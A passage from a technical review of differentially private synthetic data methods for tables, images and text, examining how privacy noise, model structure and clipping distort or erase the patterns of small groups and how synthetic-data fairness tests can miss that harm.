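Because an attribute can have several parents, PrivBayes can capture patterns that involve three or more attributes, which MST can't. But this network leaves out any direct effect of ethnic group on return. PrivBayes limits the size of each table because larger tables have smaller counts, which noise easily distorts. *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks* (Bao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that adds noise, sets negative values to zero and then rescales the table.

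AIM chooses its marginals one at a time. As McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) explain in *AIM*, it starts with single attributes, fits a distribution, and looks for a marginal that this distribution reproduces badly. It measures that marginal, fits again and repeats. When a round adds little information, AIM halves the noise for the next one, which uses up the privacy budget faster and leaves fewer rounds. On six datasets, its average error on three-attribute marginals was 8.4 times lower than MST's. *PRISMA* (2026), a method for synthesizing data from cars, adopted AIM because it had performed best in a benchmark. The 2022 comparison measured error over all records together, so it does not show how small groups fared.

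### Why a small group's pattern may go unmeasured

AIM scores each candidate table with this formula:

score = w · (error − √(2/π) · σ · n)

The error is the difference between the real table and the current fit, added up over all cells. The next term is the expected error after AIM measures the table, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of cells. The bracket is therefore the expected improvement. The weight w reflects how relevant the table is to the statistics the user requested. AIM chooses a table at random, with higher-scoring tables more likely to be chosen.

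If AIM has only the hospital's overall diabetes rate, not the separate rates of 30 percent for the minority and 10 percent for everyone else, it estimates 43 minority patients with diabetes instead of 120. Each of the table's four cells is off by about 77 patients, for a total error of 307. Suppose also that half the patients are over sixty, and 12 percent of them return, compared with 8 percent of younger patients. Without the table of age by return, each of its four cells is off by 100, for a total error of 400. A gap of four percentage points between two large groups therefore ranks above a gap of twenty points between a small group and everyone else.

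For two groups and a yes-or-no attribute, the error is

4 · N · p · (1 − p) · gap

where N is the number of records and p is the minority's share. For small groups, the error is roughly proportional to the group's size. At ε = 1, AIM would start with noise of about σ = 30 on the hospital's four columns, so the expected error of a four-cell table is about 96. If the minority had 100 members instead of 400, the error would be only 79. The score would be negative, and AIM would be unlikely to measure the table until its noise had fallen.

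The threshold is much higher for detailed patterns. A table of ethnic group by diabetes by eighty single years of age has 320 cells and an expected error of about 7,700. If the fit already has the right number of minority patients, getting their ages and diabetes status completely wrong adds at most 800 to its error. A pattern found only among these patients could not justify measuring the table until σ fell to about 3.

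AIM would probably measure all six pairs of the hospital's columns eventually. But a table with twelve columns has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and AIM may use up its privacy budget before it measures the ones that matter to a minority group.

### Experiments that isolate the causes

Unequal errors can come from overly simple models, too few records, privacy noise, or a structure that the synthesizer chose to suit the majority. Andrey and colleagues separated these four causes with artificial data. Each record had six yes-or-no attributes, one of which marked membership in a test group.

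| Setting | Test group's share | Test group's patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | Slightly more complex than the other group's |
| Fewer samples | 10% | As in the base setting |
| Higher complexity | 50% | One attribute depends on three others, not two |
| Double disadvantage | 10% | As in the higher-complexity setting |

The team generated ten random versions of each setting, with 40,000 records per version, and compared how faithfully each synthesizer reproduced the two groups. They tested the private synthesizers MST, AIM and PrivBayes. They also tested non-private versions of MST and AIM, as well as GreedyBayes, a non-private relative of PrivBayes.

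Groups with few records were at a disadvantage even without privacy noise. Every non-private synthesizer reproduced the test group less faithfully when that group made up 10 percent of the data. PrivBayes at ε = 100 was nearly perfect overall but showed a small bias of the same kind.

MST is too simple to represent the full patterns in any of the four settings. In the base setting, its errors rarely differed much between the groups, but in the higher-complexity setting they were nearly always larger for the test group. Privacy noise made no visible difference because MST's errors from oversimplifying were so much larger.

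Experiments with AIM provide evidence that the structure a synthesizer chooses can suit the majority better than the minority. Without privacy protection, AIM reproduced two groups of the same size about equally well, even when the test group was more complex. The disparity was larger when the test group was both small and complex than when it was only small. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM chose links between attributes that fitted the majority but were too simple for the minority. The extra disparity from complexity disappeared when they fitted each group separately, which supports their explanation.

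Privacy noise worsened the disparity for small groups with both AIM and PrivBayes. At ε = 1, AIM also did worse on the complex group when the two groups were equal in size, probably because the noise disrupted its choice of links. With weaker privacy, at ε = 10 and ε = 100, AIM's rule for reducing noise made it stop early, and its synthetic data were less accurate than at ε = 1.

### Results on American Community Survey records

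Andrey and colleagues then used about 490,000 real records from the American Community Survey, covering white and black residents of the five most populous states, with roughly ten white people for every black person. They split the data at random ten times, and each time generated 500,000 synthetic records from 80 percent of the real ones.

The table below gives the average error in two-way marginals within each group, multiplied by 100. An error of 8.8 means that about 9% of the group's synthetic records would have to move to another cell to match the real data. The last two columns come from fitting a separate model to each group.

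| Synthesizer | White men, one model | Black women, one model | White men, separate models | Black women, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.86 | 8.80 | 2.57 | 8.51 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 1.95 | 8.10 | 1.41 | 4.59 |
| AIM, no privacy | 3.17 | 11.21 | 1.55 | 3.16 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 5.72 | 14.99 | 5.64 | 10.93 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 100 | 3.93 | 13.74 | 3.16 | 6.07 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.85 | 16.59 | 5.62 | 15.43 |
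| MST, no privacy | 7.55 | 16.39 | 4.81 | 6.32 |

With one model for everyone, errors for black women were two to four times those for white men, and black men also had higher errors than white women. Removing privacy barely changed MST's errors. AIM's gap between black women and white men was 5.9 points at ε = 1 and 8.0 points without privacy.

Part of each gap comes from how the team measured error. Even a perfect synthesizer draws records at random, and a group with a tenth as many records will show about three times as much random error. But the lowest error for black women in any test was 2.63, so random draws can explain only a small part of errors of 8 to 16.

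The comparison with and without privacy also has a weakness. MST and AIM have no official non-private versions, so Andrey and colleagues wrote their own. Their MST removes the noise and always picks the best-scoring pair. Their AIM also drops the rule for reducing noise, so it takes a fixed number of measurements and may stop at a different point from the private version. To save computing time, they also limited the number of measurements and fitting steps in all AIM runs. The MST result is therefore good evidence that MST's disparity does not depend on noise. The AIM result shows that a large disparity can exist without noise, but the gap may have widened because of the other changes.

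The losses for downstream models were smaller and less regular. The team trained classifiers to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold and tested them on real records. This table shows how many points of AUC, multiplied by 100, each group lost when the training data were synthetic:

| Synthesizer, one model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
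| AIM, ε = 1 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AIM, no privacy | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.93 | 10.35 | 8.03 | 9.95 |
| MST, no privacy | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |

With AIM, black people lost more than white people of the same sex. At ε = 1, black men lost 0.84 points more than white men, but the gap was still 0.60 points without privacy. For women, the racial gap was slightly larger without privacy than at ε = 1. With MST, women lost more than men and race made little difference, although MST had reproduced black people's records much less faithfully. The AIM result also depends on the score. At ε = 1, black women lost the least of the four groups on balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of correct predictions for people above and below the income threshold.

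### Fitting each group separately

Fitting a separate model to each group prevents the majority from determining the structure for everyone. It also uses little extra privacy budget, because each person belongs to only one group, so every group's model can use almost all of the budget. Andrey and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the budget to measure the size of each group. This is enough for groups of many thousands, but at ε = 1 the count of the hospital's 400 minority patients would typically be off by about 140.

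Without privacy protection, separate models reduced AIM's error for black women from 11.2 to 3.2 and MST's from 16.4 to 6.3. The number of real records was the same, so most of the original error must have come from the shared model rather than a shortage of data.

Separate models barely helped at ε = 1. AIM's error for black women fell only from 8.8 to 8.5, and its error in tables of three attributes rose. The cause is noise, which has a larger effect when each model learns from only one group's records. With separate AIM models, going from no privacy to ε = 1 added 5.4 points to the error for black women but only 1.0 for white men.

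Privacy noise matters even though switching privacy off left the disparity in place in the earlier comparison, which used one model for everyone. The best remedy is to model each group separately. This removes most of the disparity when an organization needs little or no privacy, but the noise required for strong privacy makes it ineffective. The two causes therefore overlap, and an analyst can't assign each a fixed share of the disparity.

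Separate models gave mixed results for classifiers. With AIM at ε = 10, all four groups lost less than with one model, and black women's loss fell from 1.27 to 0.75 points, slightly below white women's. At ε = 1, black people lost more than with one model. With MST, black men's loss rose from 8.0 to 16.2 points even without privacy, although their records had become far more faithful on average. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models may have missed relationships useful for predicting income that the shared model captured.

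### Group shares with PrivBayes and PATE-GAN

*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) examined how private synthesizers change the size of groups. PrivBayes made the groups more equal in size (the Robin Hood effect), while PATE-GAN made the majority larger at the minority's expense (the Matthew effect). Stronger privacy generally increased both effects. The team trained ten generators for each setting, using US census data on income, Texas hospital records, shopping data and images of handwritten digits.

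They attribute the PrivBayes result to the removal of negative counts, which also moved people in the census. Suppose PrivBayes counts the hospital's patients by ethnic group, sex and single year of age. Each combination of sex and age has an average of 2.5 minority patients and 60 others. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, setting negative counts to zero raises the average minority count to about 6.4 but leaves the majority's almost unchanged. The minority grows from 400 patients to about 1,020, or from 4 to nearly 10 percent of the total. The extra patients contain no information about the real ones, so they weaken the patterns in the minority's data.

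*PATE-GAN* trains a generator, a neural network that produces artificial records, against models that classify records as real or artificial. The synthesizer splits the real data among several "teacher" models, each trained only on its own part. The teachers vote on whether each artificial record looks real, and the synthesizer adds noise to the votes. A "student" model learns from the noisy results, and the generator learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. The noise protects privacy because the student and generator get information about the real data only through these votes.

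If ten teachers split the hospital's data, each gets 960 majority patients but only 40 minority patients. Suppose that, with so few minority examples, only four of the ten classify a realistic minority record as real. The student will usually learn that such records are fake, and the generator will stop producing them. Ganev and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it directly. In their experiments, PATE-GAN produced hardly any members of groups below about 10 percent of the income data or 25 percent of the hospital data, except at the strictest privacy setting. When they cut the number of images of the digit 8 to a tenth of the largest class, PATE-GAN generated no 8s at all. This happened even without privacy protection, so noise can't have been the only cause.

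Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on small groups, or their accuracy on those groups varied more from run to run, whether the synthesizer had enlarged or shrunk the group. Accuracy could also fall for groups that resembled the minority. When the images contained few 8s, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's data became worse at recognizing 2, 5 and 9, perhaps because these digits look similar to 8. At very strict privacy settings, PATE-GAN's output showed a link between sex and the outcome, even though the team had balanced the original data to have none.

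Results for PATE-GAN depend on which implementation a team used. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tested six public implementations and found that none matched the accuracy in the original paper and all leaked more information than their privacy guarantees allowed. Instead of separate teachers, two of them, including the original authors' first release, used a single model with access to all the real data. The noisy votes and the explanation based on the data each teacher receives therefore don't apply to those two.

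## How fairness tests can miss the harm

Andrey and colleagues could see which groups lost accuracy because they tested their classifiers on real records. A developer who receives only a synthetic table has to test on synthetic records too. If the synthesizer left out a minority group's pattern, the pattern is missing from both the training data and the test data, so the test can't reveal the loss of accuracy.

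### A classifier that passes its test

Suppose a hospital wants to predict complications after surgery from whether a patient has an earlier visit on record. Half the patients in each group have one. Among majority patients, an earlier visit is a sign of poor health, and complications follow for 80 percent of those with a visit and 20 percent of those without. Many minority patients see a doctor only when they are already very ill, so their pattern is reversed, with complications for 30 percent of those with an earlier visit and 70 percent of those without.

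The minority makes up 4 percent of patients. The synthesizer measures the size of each group and the overall link between earlier visits and complications, but not the link within each group. It therefore gives both groups the same complication rates, 78 percent for patients with an earlier visit and 22 percent for those without one. A classifier trained on its output predicts complications for everyone with an earlier visit.

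| Patients | Accuracy on synthetic records | Accuracy on real records |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 78% | 80% |
| Minority | 78% | 30% |
| Everyone | 78% | 78% |

A classifier trained on the real records, with group as an input, would be right for 70 percent of minority patients. Training on synthetic records instead lowers that figure by 40 points, yet the test on synthetic data shows no gap between the groups. The test also gets the overall accuracy right, so checking only overall accuracy on the hospital's real patients would seem to confirm its result.

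Overfitting can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. According to *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), this can happen when the classifier learns a generator's accidental errors and the synthetic test set contains the same errors. Testing on the output of a separately trained generator reduced this overestimate. But that would not help the hospital's developer if both generators left out the same difference between groups.

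### Fairness on synthetic and real records

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, measured how far such tests mislead. They used Adult, which has US census income data on 32,561 people, and COMPAS, which has records of 7,214 criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. They also made a version of COMPAS with some recorded outcomes changed to remove racial discrimination. They generated synthetic versions with PrivBayes and two methods that combine a neural generator with a privately trained classifier, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10.

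They compared the groups' rates of positive predictions (high income or reoffending) and their error rates, such as the share of real high earners that a model found. Models looked fairer on synthetic test records than they were on real ones, except on Adult at ε = 0.1. Training on synthetic data could also create a gap between groups. On the adjusted COMPAS data, a model trained on real records predicted reoffending for 49 percent of Black defendants and 46 percent of white defendants. After training on PrivBayes data at ε = 10, the figures were 59 and 30 percent.

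*Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to seven synthesizers. They include MWEM PGM, which selects what to measure much as AIM does, and PATE-CTGAN, a neural generator similar to PATE-GAN. The table gives the gap in positive prediction rates at ε = 5, in percentage points, between men and women for Adult and between Black and white defendants for COMPAS. It doesn't show which group had the higher rate.

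| Training data | Adult: real test | Adult: synthetic test | COMPAS: real test | COMPAS: synthetic test | Adjusted COMPAS: real test | Adjusted COMPAS: synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 18.9 | – | 20.5 | – | 2.5 | – |
| MWEM PGM | 16.8 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| MST | 8.3 | 7.2 | 18.2 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| PrivBayes | 5.1 | 3.5 | 21.1 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
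| PATE-CTGAN | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

For MWEM PGM, MST and PrivBayes, the synthetic test understated the gap in all nine comparisons. MST did the most damage on the adjusted data, where it brought back most of the racial gap that the team had removed, and the synthetic test showed only half of the gap that came back. The errors were less consistent for the gap in the share of true positives found, which the synthetic test understated in six of the nine comparisons and overstated in three.

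Accuracy was even more misleading for some neural generators. A model trained on data from one of them, DP-CTGAN, was 99.9 percent accurate for both men and women when tested on synthetic records. On real records, it was 88.9 percent accurate for women and 69.3 percent for men. DP-CTGAN had produced almost no high earners, so a model could score nearly 100 percent on its data by predicting a low income for everyone. The same prediction would be about as accurate as this model on real records, where 89 percent of women and 70 percent of men have low incomes.

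Synthetic data from MWEM PGM came close to real data for both training and testing, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that it could replace real records in both. This improves on the 2021 results, but the COMPAS table had only five columns, so there were few relationships for the synthetic data to miss. The experiments also provide little evidence about small groups. The 2023 paper calls women in Adult the minority, but they make up about a third of the records, and Black defendants outnumber white ones in COMPAS.

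### Synthetic images

Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) found in *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* that training classifiers with differentially private synthetic images can widen the gaps between subgroups. Pereira and colleagues attribute this largely to rarity, because the disadvantaged classes in image collections are often also rare.

Image generators have improved since then. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, got much better results than earlier methods by starting with a model trained on public images and using the private images only to fine-tune it. But better images on average do not guarantee equal quality for rare groups. *PFGuard* (Kim, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes a remaining conflict between fairness and privacy, in which a developer may give a minority image more weight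 for fairness and the privacy mechanism may then suppress that image's influence.

### Auditing with synthetic data

The same problem affects outside auditors, who check whether a company's model treats groups fairly. Auditors who hold real records become a target for hackers. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) proposes that an auditor make a synthetic copy of the data on receipt, delete the original, and use the copy to test any later model.

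Yuan and Wang tried this at ε = 1 with a basic version of MST, which spends half the privacy budget on single columns and half on the pairs that connect them in a tree. They tested three models on Adult and one each on COMPAS and a diabetes dataset, using six fairness measures and averaging over 100 synthetic datasets. In all five cases, the average difference between the synthetic and real results was below 0.1, or ten percentage points, which they consider a good approximation.

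Some failures are much worse than the average suggests. On Adult, one model predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 19.3 points on real records but only 1.1 points on synthetic ones. Another model's gap on a different measure was 34.6 points on real records and 3.1 on synthetic ones. An auditor who allowed gaps of up to five points would pass all three Adult models on all six measures using synthetic data, but would fail them on 11 of those 18 tests using real data.

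An average error below ten points is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of the real gaps were small. For the first of these models, the average error was 7.8 points, compared with 9.2 points for an auditor who reported a gap of zero on every measure without looking at any data. The comparison is similarly close for the other four models.

A likely cause is that the tree links sex directly to only a few columns, while the models base their predictions on many. Yuan and Wang got more accurate results when they added a direct link between sex and the recorded outcome, but an auditor can't add a link to the predictions of a model that hasn't been built yet. Yuan and Wang compared only women with men, so their study provides no evidence about audits for small groups.

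### The NIST Diverse Community data

NIST created a shared benchmark to study such failures. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (Sen, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes three sets of real records with 24 columns from the 2019 American Community Survey. The national set covers 27,254 people in 20 varied areas, and 22 percent of the people are Black and 9 percent are Asian.

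The benchmark draws attention to harm that can arise when a group's members are spread across many combinations of attributes, even if the group is no smaller than others. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, spread evenly over five occupations. In the first group, occupation determines education, so a table of occupation by education has five occupied cells with 20 people in each. In the second, each occupation is split equally among four levels of education, so the group fills 20 cells with five people in each. An agency that suppresses counts below ten would remove every cell for the second group and none for the first. Sen and colleagues call this spread subpopulation dispersal, and measure it by dividing the number of occupied cells after adding a column by the number before. Adding education to a table of occupations gives a ratio of 1 for the first group and 4 for the second.

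Researchers collected 453 protected versions of the data, made with 33 techniques. They scored some of the national versions on how well each reproduced four-column tables for the four largest combinations of race and sex, with 1,000 as a perfect score. Scores were generally lower for groups with more dispersed records. The table shows a selection of these results. IPF is a method that repeatedly rescales a table to match measured totals. The last column gives the share of unique real records that reappeared unchanged, a simple sign of privacy loss.

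| Version | Overall score | Gap between groups | Unique records reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, not differentially private | 901 | 12 | 23% |
| Sarus, ε = 10 | 905 | 37 | 14% |
| MST, ε = 10 | 906 | 101 | 14% |
| IPF, ε = 10 | 904 | 157 | 15% |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 964 | 46 | 19% |
| Random 40% of the real records | 967 | 23 | 40% |

The first four versions have nearly the same overall score, so a buyer who compared only those scores would miss that their gaps range from 12 to 157. AIM scored about as well overall as a random sample of 40 percent of the real records, but its gap was twice as large. Each row describes a single release, so small differences mean little. The comparison also leaves out Asian and Native American residents, whose groups are smaller.

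Distortion can also make a real inequality harder to see. MST and a synthesizer based on decision trees both slightly strengthened the link between high education and high income among Black women. Someone studying pay in the synthetic data would therefore underestimate how much less Black women gain from a degree. Sen and colleagues found that no method combined high accuracy, similar accuracy across groups and negligible privacy leaks.

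### Why studies disagree

Published results differ even for the same synthesizer. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) found that three of four synthesizers often made classifiers less fair, while results with MST stayed close to those with real data. Pereira and colleagues, however, found a racial gap of 18.5 points with MST, compared with 2.5 with real data. On the same adjusted data, PrivBayes produced a gap of 29 points in the 2021 study and 6.5 in the 2023 study, although the later study used stricter privacy.

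Researchers disagree partly because they measure fairness differently. A gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for everyone. In the 2021 study, training on PrivBayes data at ε = 0.1 reduced the gap in high-income predictions between men and women from 16 to 11 points. But the share of high earners that the model correctly identified fell from 41 to 12 percent for women and from 53 to 27 percent for men, widening the gap between them. Studies that report only one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A model trained on PATE-CTGAN data got a perfect fairness score on the Adult dataset by predicting that nobody had a high income.

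Averaging can also hide the harm, because researchers often combine small groups into one category or report a single score for all records. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) rightly recommends checking each subgroup separately, but a small group may have too few real test records to give a clear answer.

Suppose a model is right for 40 of 50 minority patients, or 80 percent. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy is

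p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.80 ± 1.96 · √(0.80 × 0.20/50) = 0.80 ± 0.11

If a model is 80 percent accurate on a test group of 50 patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent. With 5,000 patients, the interval would be 79 to 81 percent. In a group of only 50, chance can hide an eight-point drop in accuracy caused by the synthesizer, or produce an apparent drop when the synthesizer did no harm. Measures that use only some of the patients are even less certain. If five of the 50 have complications and the model identifies four of them, the interval for the share it finds is 28 to 99 percent.

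Some researchers fill such gaps with artificial test records. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) uses them to estimate how a model performs on subgroups and rare cases, and *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) does so by age, sex and ethnicity. These researchers have real records to check the generator against. Without real records, adding artificial ones narrows the interval around a figure that may be wrong. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026), which studies artificial records added to enlarge rare classes, states that synthetic data cannot be used to establish its own validity.

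The organization that holds the real data could run the test instead. A hospital could test the developer's model on 50 minority patients whose records it had kept out of the synthesizer, then publish the number of correct predictions with Laplace noise added. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 patients, or 2.8 percentage points. Random variation in which patients are chosen already has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the noise would widen the margin of error only from about 11 points to 12. Each further test on the same patients would use more of the privacy budget, so the hospital would have to limit the number of tests.

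## Text generators trained with clipped and noisy gradients

Hospitals also hold free text, such as discharge summaries, which table synthesizers can't reproduce. To make a synthetic version, an organization usually fine-tunes a public language model on its private texts with DP-SGD, then samples new texts from the model.

Developers often steer the sampling with control codes, which are labels that they place in front of each text during training. For a discharge summary, these might give the diagnosis and the patient's sex and ethnic group. The hospital later supplies a set of codes, and the model writes a note to match. If the hospital supplies each code as often as it occurs in the real notes, every group keeps its share of the collection, so any distortion is in what the notes say. (The codes' frequencies also come from private records, so a complete privacy guarantee has to cover them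 too.)

### One step of DP-SGD

A training program works through the texts in batches. For each text it computes a gradient, g, which shows how changing each of the model's parameters would change its error on that text. The gradient's length, or norm, ‖g‖, is usually large when the model predicts the text badly. Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch and takes a small step that reduces the error. DP-SGD takes this step instead:

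new θ = θ − (η/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and B for the number of texts in the batch. C, the clipping norm, is the maximum length of any one text's gradient after clipping. The noise is a separate random number for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation z · C, where the developer sets z. Because no text can contribute more than C, noise proportional to C can hide whether a particular text was in the batch. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so a longer training run needs more noise for the same ε.

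Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. A familiar text with a gradient norm of 0.5 has its gradient multiplied by min(1, 1/0.5) = 1, which leaves it unchanged. An unusual text with a norm of 5 has its gradient multiplied by 1/5. Clipping therefore reduces the unusual text's influence from ten times that of the familiar text to twice. The unusual text never ends up with less influence than the familiar one, but it loses much of the extra influence it had because the model predicted it badly. This slows learning from the texts that have the most to teach the model.

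Suppose a batch of 256 texts has 250 familiar ones, whose gradients all point one way, and six unusual ones, whose gradients all point another way, at right angles to the first. Without clipping, the familiar gradients add up to a length of 125 and the unusual ones to 30. Clipping leaves the first total unchanged but cuts the second to 6, so the step turns towards the familiar texts. If z is 0.8, the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.8. That is less than 1 percent of the familiar texts' total but 13 percent of the unusual texts' clipped total, and it would be 80 percent if the batch held only one unusual text.

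### When a small group's text is unusual

A text is unusual in this sense if the model assigns its words low probability. A model trained mostly on standard English will tend to be bad at predicting dialect spellings, names from less common languages, and the names of small places. If a group contributes few texts, the model also has few opportunities to learn to predict them, so their gradients stay large for longer.

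Text about a small group isn't necessarily unusual, though. Doctors write the discharge summaries, and they may describe minority patients in the same phrases they use for other patients. The model may also have learned a small group's vocabulary from public text before it was trained on private data.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this last point in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. They had each version write about 250 other topics from its original public training data and checked the claims. The private and non-private versions were about equally accurate, so the noise had not damaged what the model had already learned. Private training mainly affects what a model still has to learn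 from the private texts, so it does less damage to a model's knowledge of groups that public text covers well.

### The first evidence of unequal costs

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) was the first paper to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups. Its clearest experiment used images of handwritten digits, with the number of 8s in the training data cut from 5,851 to 500 and about 6,000 images of every other digit. After ordinary training, the model recognized 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 6, it recognized 77 percent of 8s and 98 percent of 2s.

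Clipping without noise lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93 percent, and so did noise without clipping. Most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the two. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Without clipping, the gradients for the 8s were large enough to outweigh the noise, and without noise, a clipped gradient could still move the model in the right direction. With both, the clipped gradients were about as small as the noise. The clipping norm was 1, but after 60 passes through the data the average gradient for the 8s still had a norm of 110, compared with 11 for common digits.

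The same paper tested models that labeled tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models, at ε of about 4 and 9, learned the standard tweets almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on the African-American ones than the ordinary model did. However, because the private model had learned the original task too slowly, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had added an emoji to about 90 percent of the tweets, with a different emoji for each combination of dialect and label. A model could succeed by learning these four emojis, two of which were rare. The experiment therefore shows that DP-SGD has trouble with rare signals, but it is weak evidence about how DP-SGD handles the grammar or vocabulary of African-American English.

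Even these first experiments had exceptions. In a set of wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles although the class was fairly small. In a test of next-word prediction on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, private models did worse than the ordinary one for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, but much better for users with tiny vocabularies. Those users posted mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder, and private models tend to predict whatever is most common. A small group may therefore lose no accuracy if its texts are simple.

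### Later explanations and a disputed remedy

Later work suggests that a group's size matters less than how difficult its examples are to learn. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews several explanations for the unequal losses in accuracy. One team found that even an overrepresented group can lose more accuracy if its gradients are larger, for example because its data are more complex. Another showed that losses depend on how close a group's examples lie to the boundary between two predictions, where a small disturbance can change the answer. A third attributed the losses more to the change in the step's direction, as in the batch of 256 texts, than to the change in its length.

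Researchers had often reused settings such as the step size from an ordinary model when training a private one. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues reported that private models need not be less fair if developers choose these settings specifically for private training. Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on tables and images at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Tuning often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the unequal losses. Results also varied with the dataset and the measure. On census income data, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. Each trial on private data also leaks a little information, which developers must count against the privacy budget.

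### Whether new facts survive

These experiments trained classifiers, but a text generator has to learn much more than a label. The ContinuousBench study tests whether a generator can pass on facts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on about 200,000 records, sampled synthetic text from it, and trained a second model on that text. Both models started from the same public model, so the second could not gain from learning from a stronger one. The team then asked the second model short questions whose answers appeared in about 200 or more records. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with four billion parameters.

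| Training data | Invented creatures | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real records | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Synthesis alone lowered scores by about four or five points, and privacy accounted for most of the remaining loss. At ε = 10, training on the synthetic text produced a lower news score than no extra training at all. The private text still resembled the real records overall. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, synthetic text about the creatures scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10. An organization that checked only style and topics would probably miss the drop in model performance.

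The facts were lost during private training, not during sampling. Liu and colleagues also trained the second model directly on the real records with DP-SGD, and it did only slightly better. Repetition helped, but on the news questions, models trained on private synthetic text began to outperform the untrained model only when about 600 records supported the answer. The rarest facts were hard to learn even without privacy protection. When a fact about a creature appeared in a single record, the model trained on the real text answered only 5 percent of such questions correctly.

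Liu's team hypothesizes that clipping is part of the cause. The model gives low probability to names, numbers and other rare tokens (words or parts of words), so they tend to produce large gradients, which clipping reduces most. This can't be the whole explanation, because clipping multiplies a record's entire gradient by one factor and so doesn't weaken a rare name relative to the ordinary words around it. The team also used a clipping norm of 0.001, which is so low that it probably shortened nearly every gradient to the same length. Noise may matter more. Every record in a batch helps teach the model common words and a typical style, but only a few mention a particular creature, and their combined contribution to the gradient may be too small to stand out from the noise.

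Ramesh and colleagues found a similar threshold with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They repeated each fact 1 to 60 times in each pass through the data and made 15 passes. When trained without privacy protection, a small pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 exposures. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the team tested only five facts at each frequency and used an old model with one fixed clipping norm.

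In the hospital example, 120 of the 400 minority patients have diabetes. A private generator could write plausibly about their diabetes, because public text and the majority's notes also describe the disease. Many of these patients take a traditional remedy that interferes with their medication. If only their notes mention this, the generator would probably fail to learn it. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models write incorrect claims in place of facts they have not learned, so the synthetic notes might name a more common remedy rather than none.

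### Shorter and less varied text

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, examined the quality of the generated text. They fine-tuned five language models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, on three collections: book summaries, Reddit posts about mental health, and interviews about how a relative or acquaintance had died. For each model and collection, they compared texts generated without differential privacy and with it at ε = 10, 5 and 1.

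Stronger privacy made the texts much shorter. At ε = 1, one model's accounts of deaths averaged 31 tokens, compared with 184 without privacy. Another model's fell from 203 to 105. Across the three models that the paper discusses in detail, the reduction ranged from 43 to 83 percent. (The paper gives the smallest reduction as 77 percent, because it divides by the shorter length instead of the longer one.)

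The share of distinct word pairs also fell, by 9 to 29 percent. Shorter texts usually contain less repetition, so this figure probably understates the loss of variety. Sentences contained more grammatical errors too.

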